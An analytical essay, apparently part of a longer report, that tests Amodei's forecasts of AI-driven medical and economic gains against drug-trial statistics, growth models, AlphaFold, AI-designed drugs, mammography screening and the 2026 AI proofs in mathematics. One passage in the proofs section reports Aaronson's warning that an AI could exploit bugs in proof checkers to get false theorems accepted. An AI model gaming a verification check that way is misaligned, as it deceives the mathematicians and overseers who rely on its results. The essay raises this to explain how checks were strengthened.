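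Her claim about drug approvals is too gloomy. The main drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 46 a year from 2015 to 2024. The number roughly doubled, but that took about fifteen years. By a slightly different count, IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) lists 53 new drugs launched in the United States in 2025 and 79 worldwide.

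The American Cancer Society reports that the US cancer death rate also fell, by 34 percent between 1991 and 2022, partly because fewer people smoke. The decline, about 1.3 percent a year, contradicts Javorsky but is slower than Amodei's 2 percent. Little has changed for her own example, cancer of the oesophagus. The five-year survival rate was 20 percent when her father fell ill in 2011 and is 21.9 percent now.

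Schuhmacher and colleagues cite a finding that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a total fall of roughly 99 percent. During those decades, biologists learned to read genes and chemists learned to test thousands of compounds at a time, but better science at the start of the process did not make the whole process cheaper. Several things contributed to the decline, including stricter safety rules and the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs, so it does not prove that intelligence is useless. But it does make it hard to believe that faster discovery will be enough to produce the promised results.

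### Amodei's returns to intelligence

Amodei accepts more of this than his critics usually mention. He borrows the economic idea of marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of something. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon.

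He lists reasons that extra intelligence may not help much. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where clever people have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even vastly more computing power would let people predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws and habits slow progress, and the laws of physics set fixed limits. He concludes that a cure for cancer may have a minimum development time that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

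He still expects biology to move ten times faster, mainly because he thinks a few discoveries matter far more than the rest. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. CRISPR, the gene-editing method, is one example. He believes talent limits the rate of such discoveries, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have been made much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

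This is a serious argument, but his evidence has other explanations. Scientists who make one great discovery also get more money, better students and more attention, which helps them make the next. He also says promising work often stalls for years because other scientists won't support it, as happened with mRNA vaccines. That is a failure of institutions, which is closer to Javorsky's diagnosis than to his own.

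CRISPR's later history also bears on Amodei's timetable of five to ten years. Researchers showed in 2012 that it could cut DNA at a chosen place, and Britain approved the first treatment based on it, for two inherited blood disorders, in November 2023. That took eleven years, even though doctors had understood the genetic cause of both diseases for decades. A tenfold increase in discoveries of this kind would eventually lead to many more treatments, but if each one took as long as CRISPR, none would reach patients within Amodei's timetable.

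### Which parts of the formula he disputes

Amodei can answer that the worked example gives AI too small a role, because in the table AI speeds up only discovery. He imagines a virtual biologist that also designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents new instruments, so p would be much larger than a third. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) cautions that impressive speed-ups often come from optimized conditions or single sub-tasks, and that people can judge the gain only after counting the effort of checking what the AI proposes.

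He also expects the remaining steps to shrink. He says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to distinguish that from chance. Larger effects do require much smaller trials, because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect one-fifth the size of the usual variation between patients, a simple trial needs about 390 people in each group. If the effect is three times larger, 44 are enough. A trial of that size can fill up quickly, but its patients must still be followed for the full period the trial measures, so a very good drug saves more time on recruitment than on follow-up.

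Better measurement could shorten the follow-up as well. If a blood test reliably showed within a month whether a cancer drug was working, nobody would have to wait years to find out. Regulators already accept some early signs like this under accelerated approval, and drugs that take this route finish clinical development about three years sooner, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. But early signs can mislead, since some drugs shrink tumours without lengthening lives.

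Amodei puts the delay for a drug that works really well at about one year from end to end, and much of his forecast depends on this number. If he is right, researchers could try a treatment in people, learn from its failure and try again several times within a decade, instead of the one attempt they get if each takes eight or nine years. His evidence is the Covid vaccines, which took nine months and in his view should have taken two, but Javorsky raises good objections to that comparison. His number is plausible for infections, but Alzheimer's disease develops over decades, so he would first need the better measurements that he hopes AI will invent.

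Finally, the formula describes a single project, whereas Amodei cares about how many can run at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar distinction, drawing on the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more computing power tend to take on bigger problems rather than finish the old ones sooner. Running a hundred nine-year drug projects at once doesn't shorten any of them, but it delivers a hundred drugs after nine years. The paper limits this advantage to routine work, arguing that new problems have to wait for human judgment. Amodei assumes an AI that can supply that judgment too.

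### Fewer failures

Most drugs that enter trials fail, so a higher success rate would give patients more drugs even if each still took as long to develop. According to Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, from 2014 to 2023, 47 percent of drugs passed phase I, 28 percent of those passed phase II, 55 percent of those passed phase III, and regulators approved 92 percent of those that remained. Multiplied together, these rates give a drug entering phase I a 6.7 percent chance of approval.

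Roland reports that 75 percent of small companies' AI-enabled drugs passed phase I in the latest three years. In phase II they did no better than other small companies' drugs, and too few had completed phase III to judge. The table replaces the industry's average phase I rate with that 75 percent, then adds two hypothetical cases. It keeps the approval rate at 92 percent throughout.

| Case | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Chance of approval | Drugs tested per approval |
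| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry, 2014–2023 | 47% | 28% | 55% | 6.7% | 15 |
| AI-enabled rate in phase I | 75% | 28% | 55% | 10.6% | 9.4 |
| Phase II rate doubled as well | 75% | 56% | 55% | 21% | 4.7 |
| 90 percent in every phase | 90% | 90% | 90% | 67% | 1.5 |

The second row makes AI look somewhat better than it is, because it compares a small group of carefully chosen programs with the whole industry. Even so, at those success rates the same number of candidates would produce 60 percent more drugs, a large gain for patients. A tenfold gain would require success rates of about 90 percent in all three phases, far above anything the industry has achieved.

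The improvement came in phase I, where drugs mostly fail because they are unsafe. Chemists have large libraries of compounds whose side effects they already know, so AI has good data to learn from. In phases II and III, drugs mostly fail because they don't work. Most of the AI-enabled programs used AI to design a molecule for a biological target that scientists had already picked, and a better molecule won't help if the target is wrong. We would expect this pattern from Javorsky's argument about data, although the numbers are small and AI systems that choose better targets may change it.

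Higher success rates would also bring back the shortage of patients. About two of every 15 drugs that enter phase I now reach phase III, where trials are largest. If 90 percent succeeded in each phase, about 12 would. Companies would then have to run six times as many phase III trials, and could find enough volunteers only if each trial needed far fewer of them. Amodei's prediction therefore depends on both stronger drugs and higher success rates.

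### Proving that people live longer

Ageing is harder to test than any disease, because the result that matters is a longer life. Amodei admits in a footnote to his forecast of a 150-year lifespan that people might not know within the five to ten years whether they had achieved it. That understates the problem, since someone who is 50 in 2030 won't turn 150 until 2130.

Researchers could look for an earlier sign, such as fewer deaths among old people who take the drug. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Suppose a drug halved the speed of ageing from the day a 70-year-old started taking it. After five years her body would have aged by two and a half, and her risk of dying that year would be about a fifth lower than without the drug. Averaged over the five years, her risk would be only about 10 percent lower. To distinguish that from chance, a trial would need around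 2,800 deaths, which means following well over 20,000 people her age for five years. A rich country could pay for this, but the trial would have to start almost as soon as powerful AI arrived, with the right drug on the first attempt. Even a good result would be far from showing that anyone will reach 150.

Amodei's way around this is a biomarker, a measurement in the body that shows how fast a person is ageing. He specifies that researchers must not be able to "Goodhart" it, a reference to the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people aim at it. Some laboratories already estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, but a drug might change those marks without slowing ageing itself. To rule that out, researchers have to show that people whose biomarker improves live longer, which requires the slow trial that the biomarker was supposed to replace.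 After one such trial, researchers could test later drugs faster.

Animal studies are of limited help. Amodei cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, but rats live for only about three years, and scientists can follow several generations to their deaths in the time it takes to run one human trial. Doubling the human lifespan may still be possible, but given these limits, nobody should count it as a known benefit when deciding how much risk to take in the next few years.

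### Abundance and the slow parts of the economy

The same limit applies to the promise of abundance. People want goods and services in combination. For example, a hospital that gets free diagnoses still needs nurses, beds and a building. Economists call the parts that are hard to improve weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2017, arguing that as machines make some things very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on the things machines can't yet provide, and those things then determine how fast the economy grows.

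The bottleneck formula carries over exactly if the elasticity of substitution is one half, a common assumption about how poorly one kind of work replaces another. The share p is now the share of all spending that goes to work AI can do. If AI did 30 percent of the economy's work in unlimited amounts and at no cost, total output would rise by 43 percent, and more AI work of the same kind would raise it no further. Amodei has spoken of sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. Ten years at 10 percent would multiply output by 2.6, which would require AI to do 61 percent of the economy's work on the same terms. Ten years at 20 percent would multiply output by 6.2 and require 84 percent. These shares would be smaller if people can replace scarce things with plentiful ones more easily than the formula assumes.

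Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He reckoned that within ten years companies could profitably hand about 4.6 percent of tasks to AI and would save about 14 percent of the cost of each. Multiplying the two figures gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percent a year.

Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of what AI could do around 2023, and today's systems are far more capable. But by his method, even if AI took over half of all tasks at the same 14 percent saving, productivity would rise by only about 7 percent in a decade, which is welcome but nowhere near abundance. For much more, AI would have to cut the cost of each task by far more than 14 percent, or create new products and new science. Acemoglu mostly left out new products and science because he did not expect them to matter much within ten years,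 while Amodei is counting on them.

Models of explosive growth are at the other extreme. Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by 30 percent a year or more, compared with about 3 percent now. Output doubles in 23 years at 3 percent, and in less than three at 30 percent. The models reach such rates by removing the weak links. A richer world can't simply buy more workers today, but it could if AI and robots were able to do every job. Those new workers would produce more goods, more research and still more workers. In the formula, 1 − p falls to zero and the ceiling disappears. In a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023 and found it plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but thought that nobody should be highly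 confident of it.

Growth estimates therefore range from less than 0.1 percent a year to more than 30, and most of the disagreement is about whether anything important will stay slow. Even a small share of work that AI can't do could limit growth sharply. If AI can do 99 percent of the economy's work, output can grow a hundredfold before the remaining work holds it back, but at 90 percent it can grow only tenfold. Land, energy, laws and people's preference for a human teacher or nurse could all impose such limits. Amodei has similar reservations, doubting that an AI could centrally plan an economy and expecting corruption and weak institutions to get in its way. Half of the 20 percent annual growth he envisages for poor countries would come from better economic decisions, which governments would have to accept from an AI.

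### Who would receive the gains

A growth rate is an average, so it does not show who gets richer. In the weak-link models, workers do fairly well as long as there are some jobs only people can do, because the rest of the economy depends on that scarce labor. Amodei makes the same argument for the near term. If AI does 90 percent of a job, he says, the person who does the other 10 percent becomes more productive and earns more. He expects this to stop once AI is cheap and good at everything, and says society will then need a new way of sharing income, perhaps including a universal basic income. The conditions for the fastest growth would therefore also leave most people with no work to sell, dependent on whoever owned or taxed the machines.

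Medicine already has a distribution problem. Javorsky notes on the podcast that CAR-T, a treatment that reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer, costs more than $400,000. She thinks AI could help to make it more cheaply. Amodei expects markets and voters in rich countries to spread new treatments widely, as happened with mobile phones, which were once a luxury but soon reached nearly everyone. Phones became cheap because factories could make billions of identical ones, whereas CAR-T has to be made separately for each patient. People in the poorest countries would face the full risk of a catastrophe from the start, but Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach them within five to ten years of powerful AI, and only with a huge effort by governments and charities.

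## What machine learning has delivered in science and medicine

Machine learning has already delivered a good deal in science and medicine, so bottlenecks do not stop all progress, and anyone who calls the promises empty has to account for these results. The evidence is uneven, though. One of the best-known medical results rests on a few dozen patients, while in mathematics AI has settled a question that people had worked on for more than 160 years.

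### AlphaFold in use

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Scientists have published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, but cheap gene sequencing has given them the amino acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins. In July 2021 DeepMind released the first few hundred thousand shapes that AlphaFold 2 had predicted from such sequences.

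Scientists certainly use AlphaFold, and Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 35,000 papers that cite it. Google DeepMind's promotional page *Solving an extinction mystery* credits the AlphaFold database with saving "up to 1 billion" years of research. That figure would be right if each of the 200 million predicted structures had saved someone five years of laboratory work, but most of that work would never have been done. At their average pace since the 1970s, laboratories would have needed more than 75,000 years to solve 200 million protein structures.

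The economists Hill and Stein (2026) offer a better measure in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. They first looked at the experiments that AlphaFold seemed likely to replace, and found that scientists were still solving structures in the laboratory at about the same rate as before. More than 60 percent of the structures submitted near the end of the study came from data collected after AlphaFold's release, so scientists weren't just finishing old projects.

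AlphaFold changed how crystallographers did their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, researchers beam X-rays at a crystal of the protein and reconstruct its shape from the pattern the rays make. The reconstruction is faster if they can start from the shape of a similar protein. For proteins that resembled none already solved, crystallographers used this shortcut a little under half the time before AlphaFold and about 70 percent of the time afterwards, because they could use a prediction as the starting shape.

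Hill and Stein tested whether AlphaFold helped other biologists by comparing research on proteins with and without an experimental structure in 2021. About 8 percent of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database already had one, so AlphaFold's predictions added little to what biologists knew about them. For the rest, the predictions were mostly new information. After the release, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the others.

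Hill and Stein found no such increase in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, a first step towards most drugs, and saw no shift towards the newly predicted proteins in three years. Hill and Stein could have missed an increase, because their estimate is noisy and drug companies keep many of these tests secret. They suspect that biologists must first learn more about what these proteins do.

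AlphaFold's predictions also have limits that matter for drug design. They typically show a protein in its default state, but drug designers want to know its shape with a drug attached. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones, which found that around 10 percent of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position.

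### Drugs in trials

Rentosertib is the clearest case of a drug that AI helped to create from the beginning. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a news release from PUMCH, a Beijing hospital involved in the drug's trial, about 5 million people have the disease and live three to four years on average after diagnosis. Existing drugs only slow it.

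The company Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the target, the protein TNIK, and then to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing the molecule. The previous figures for drug development suggest that this is fast.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial in which 71 patients received either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules of rentosertib, with 17 or 18 patients in each group. The trial mainly tested safety. In the treated groups, between 72 and 83 percent of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent on placebo. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a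 full breath, which falls as the disease scars more of the lungs. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

That is a difference of about 119 millilitres, but those two groups had only 35 patients in total. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. Combining these intervals gives a rough range for the difference of slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial also had three treated groups, and comparing more groups makes it more likely that one looks good by luck. Twelve weeks is also far too short to show whether patients live longer.

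A larger, phase III trial is now under way. AIAIAI.FYI's *Drugs discovered or designed with AI, tracked in the clinic*, a running list last checked on 18 November 2026, reports that its first patient received a dose in September 2026. Doctors at 47 centres in China plan to treat about 320 patients with the drug or a placebo for a year. The trial's registry entry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

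Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much closer to reaching patients. In two large trials, 69 to 71 percent of those who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Another trial compared it with deucravacitinib, an existing pill that acts on the same protein. Stein Gold (2026), who led that trial, reported in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* that 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is expected to decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve the drug, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

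People dispute whether AI deserves the credit for zasocitinib. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug before Takeda acquired it, used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Scientists already knew the drug's target. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and Peter Tummino, its president of research and development, told PharmaVoice that he would not call it the "first AI-approved drug". His denial is more believable because he would gain from the publicity if he accepted the label.

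The table lists four of the candidates that people cite as AI drugs. GB-0895 is an antibody from Generate Biomedicines, and VRG50635 was Verge Genomics' treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement.

| Candidate | Condition | What AI did | Stage in November 2026 | Next result expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped to assess compounds for a known target | FDA review | March 2027 |
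| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Optimized the antibody | Phase III | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Pulmonary fibrosis | Found the target and designed the molecule | Phase III | October 2029 |
| VRG50635 | ALS | Identified the candidate | Failed in an early trial | None |

AIAIAI.FYI lists no drug discovered or designed with AI that has full FDA approval. The one nearest to approval arguably relied on AI the least. Bilodeau (2026) writes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that few such drugs have reached trials.

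According to general FDA figures quoted by AIAIAI.FYI, about 70 percent of drugs move on from phase I, 33 percent from phase II and 25 to 30 percent from phase III, though the more recent industry rate for phase III is 55 percent. If rentosertib is a typical drug, its chance of passing phase III is somewhere between a quarter and a half, so one failure would be weak evidence about AI.

The lack of an approved drug is also weak evidence against AI. A drug that entered trials in 2021 and took the usual ten years would reach pharmacies in 2031, so even an excellent discovery method would have produced few approved drugs by now. But executives who talk as though AI already supplies new medicines are several years ahead of the evidence.

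### Mammograms

AI has done more for patients by reading scans. Sweden's breast screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to that routine or to AI-supported screening. The software was a narrow system that its developers had trained and tested on more than 200,000 mammograms, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. It scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

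AI support in mammography screening cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, and they found 29 percent more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In the final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it. Interval cancers are those doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. In both groups, 98.5 percent of healthy women got a correct all-clear.

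AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports a reduction that the trial didn't establish. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and they did. So hospitals that use two readers can cut nearly half of the reading work without missing many more cancers, which is a large benefit where radiologists are scarce. AI would save less work in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

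The value of finding the extra cancers is harder to judge. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 339 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 77. Interval cancers, which appear before the next screening, fell by only 11, from about 93 to 82. Most of the other 66 would probably have come to light later, or never. Finding a dangerous tumour two years earlier can save a woman's life, but some tumours would never have grown, and treating those does no good. The trial counted cancers, not deaths, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

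### Proofs

General-purpose models have done their most impressive work in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, 63 percent of these results were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. It puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which the paper describes as normal for mathematics at this level. The model failed on about nine out of ten of the problems, but professional mathematicians had also failed to solve them.

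Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to turn around, and human mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions only the year before. The models found the proof on 18 October and by the next day had translated it into Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so exactly that software can check every step. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

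On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of all products that use exactly one number from each row and each column. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products get a minus sign. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion such products, but cancellation between plus and minus signs allows a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

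Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent of a table with n rows takes at least about n^(c(log n)^(1/3)) additions and multiplications, for some constant c. The exponent grows with n, so no fixed power of n is enough. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker and that both proofs come with Lean versions. Mathematicians had long treated the conjecture as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 percent.

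The most famous of the 2026 results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the standard estimate of that number is off by no more than about a million. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. He released it only as computer code, in 17 million lines of Lean.

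Volunteers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), they certified that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiled without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of those programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

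Before those checks were complete, Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that proof checkers are software and have bugs, which a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit. Some past bugs allowed people to "prove" that 0 = 1. He saw no sign that an AI had exploited one here, and noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof. After AI models became good at finding such bugs, Breitner built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, which he describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). The Lean community used it on Alpöge's code.

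### Costs to science

Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof the way mathematicians usually understand proofs. Leo Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge left out a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years.

This matters for the promised benefits as well as for mathematicians' pride. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. He has no doubt that some uses would follow if people understood the new ideas in them, unless people leave the understanding to AI too. OpenAI describes its late October manuscripts as "raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organize groups to interpret them. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this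 work to be done." That is a rather weak complaint about true theorems, but experts' time is limited, and companies can now produce proofs much faster than anyone can read them.

AI may also be narrowing what scientists study. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans examined about 41 million papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026). Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics in AI-assisted research was almost 5 percent smaller. One likely reason is that machine learning needs data, which draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of it. Part of the gap in papers and citations may exist because ambitious and well-funded researchers took up AI first.

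AlphaFold had the opposite effect, leading biologists to proteins they had mostly ignored. The two findings are consistent if the effect depends on whether an AI system only draws on existing data or also supplies new information. AlphaFold learned from proteins whose structures scientists had already solved, but DeepMind then published predicted structures for nearly all the others. A company that wanted to broaden scientific research could do the same, but it would first need a field with data as good as the protein database.

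### Why proofs came before cures

Most of these differences come down to how quickly people can find out whether an answer is right.

| Result | How people check it | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | Software goes through every step | One day |
| AlphaFold's prediction for one protein | Scientists determine the structure by experiment | Months to years |
| AI-supported mammography | Doctors count the cancers that appear after screening | Almost five years, from first enrolment to final results |
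| Rentosertib, phase III only | Doctors compare treated patients with a placebo group | About three years |

When an answer can be checked quickly, people can tell whether to believe it, and developers can train a better system, because a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from each success. DeepMind trained AlphaFold this way, immediately comparing its predictions with known structures from the protein database. Researchers can't make a million attempts at curing pulmonary fibrosis and find out the same day which ones worked.

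The check must also test the right thing. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. They had done so in advance for the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done so for OpenAI's October release. Doctors face a worse version of this problem, since a drug may improve a patient's breathing after 12 weeks without lengthening the patient's life.

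This pattern has exceptions in both directions. P ≠ NP is still open, even though a computer could check a proof of it quickly, and the Covid vaccines show that doctors can sometimes test a medicine within months. Still, how quickly results can be checked explains machine learning's record better than how hard the problems are, since it would be strange to say that psoriasis is a harder problem than the Riemann hypothesis.

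The claim that no evidence supports the promises is therefore false. Biologists now study proteins they used to neglect, radiologists can screen the same number of women with much less work, and machines have proved theorems that the best mathematicians could not. The proofs also make the powerful AI that Amodei forecast much more believable than it was in 2024. But they are little evidence either way about his compressed century of medical progress. Its first serious tests will come in 2028 and 2029, with the results for the drugs in phase III trials.

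The proofs also leave open whether the risk is worth taking. If general-purpose models can outdo the best mathematicians, they may be able to do more good than sceptics expected, which raises the benefit B in the third premise. But people who fear catastrophe have always feared very capable systems, so the same evidence gives people reason to raise their estimate of p.

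## Whether the benefits need superintelligence, and need it soon

The second premise of the benefit argument covers only the benefits that people can't get without the risk. Its defenders therefore have to show that safer kinds of AI would leave much of the promised good unachieved, and that waiting for a safer superintelligence would mean losing too much.

How much risk is worth taking depends heavily on how much of the benefit safer tools could deliver. Suppose a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the full benefits would be good. If only superintelligence could deliver those benefits, the gamble would break even at a 1 in 11 risk of catastrophe, or about 9 percent. If safer tools would deliver 80 percent of them anyway, superintelligence would add only the last 20 percent, and a catastrophe would also forfeit the other 80. The break-even risk would then fall by four-fifths, to about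 1.8 percent.

### The case for narrow tools

Javorsky thinks existing kinds of AI are probably the best way to make progress against cancer. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, she describes models that scientists build for one job from carefully chosen data. Some predict whether a new compound will be toxic, others design molecules, and others help a surgeon judge whether any tumour remains at the edge of a wound. She says small companies and universities make these tools, not large companies, although AlphaFold came from Google.

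Her plan has three parts: expand the AI tools that already help in cancer medicine, fund promising biology, and repair the institutions that slow treatments down. In IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), she argues that investors put too much into computing and too little into measuring biology and collecting good data. She holds up the UK Biobank, which has tracked half a million people for about 20 years, as an example to follow. Most medical records begin when someone falls ill, so they contain little about the healthy body before then.

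Even Hassabis expects a lot from specialized systems. He told Fortune that moving drug discovery from the laboratory into computer simulation could make it 1,000 times more efficient, and he is building on AlphaFold to do this. Demsas (2026), in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, points out that AI leaders mean different things by curing cancer. Hassabis means tools like AlphaFold, while Amodei means models that train better models until one can solve almost anything. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told the story of a man who used ChatGPT to help arrange a personalized vaccine for his dog's cancer. If AlphaFold's successors produce a cancer drug, that will be a reason to build more tools like them, but not to build what Amodei has in mind.

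Some benefits don't need better AI at all. Demsas's notes give the example of hepatitis C, where existing drugs cure about 95 percent of the patients who take them, but two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment.

Narrow tools depend on good data, which Javorsky herself says cancer researchers don't have. A more general system might be able to reason from scattered evidence, or work out which data to collect. Javorsky proposes paying people to collect the data. This would help either kind of AI, but a project like the Biobank takes decades.

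### $540 billion and $7.2 billion

In her essay, Javorsky compares the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute with the $540 billion that she says private markets will spend on building superintelligence in 2026. The institute's budget is 1.3 percent of that amount. Tristan Harris, who interviewed her for the podcast, concluded that "we're actually robbing billions of dollars away" from cancer research.

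The figure for the institute's budget is about right. ACS CAN (2026), the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, asked Congress for $7.99 billion for 2027 and called that an increase of $637 million, which puts the 2026 budget at about $7.35 billion. But the institute is only one source of money for medical research. The same subtraction puts the budget of its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health, at about $47 billion, and drug companies worldwide spend well over $200 billion a year on research. The $540 billion pays for data centers that also run chatbots, advertising and office software, and few of the people funding them would say they were doing it to cure cancer.

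Most of that money would probably not go to medicine if AI companies stopped spending it. Javorsky argues that it would, citing biotechnology's share of funding, which is at a 20-year low. Time (2026) reports that AI start-ups raised over $200 billion in a year, half of all venture capital, while biopharma companies raised roughly $26 billion, or about 6.5 percent of the total. Without the AI start-ups, biopharma's share would be 13 percent even if it raised the same amount, so a falling share can't show that AI took the money. On the podcast, she says that the amount of venture funding for biotechnology is also at a 10-year low. That is better evidence, but higher interest rates have also hurt companies that won't have anything to sell for a decade.

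Some of the money might still go to medicine. If investors divided $540 billion the way venture capitalists divide their non-AI investments, biopharma would get about $70 billion, nearly ten times the institute's budget. That is a generous guess, because technology companies fund much of the spending from profits and borrowing, and they don't usually invest in drugs. Enthusiasm for AI also brings money into medicine. Investors have put billions of dollars into Isomorphic, and Roytburg (2025) reports on a billion-dollar partnership between the US government and the chipmaker AMD to build two supercomputers, partly for cancer research.

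Harris suggests redirecting a third of the AI money, which would be $180 billion a year, or 25 times the institute's budget. Researchers would run out of trial patients long before they had spent it. A much smaller sum would make a large difference. An extra billion dollars, less than 0.2 percent of the AI spending, would raise the institute's budget by about 14 percent, and Congress could provide it without slowing AI. The comparison is a good argument for spending more on cancer research, but it has little bearing on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

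### Problems of agreement

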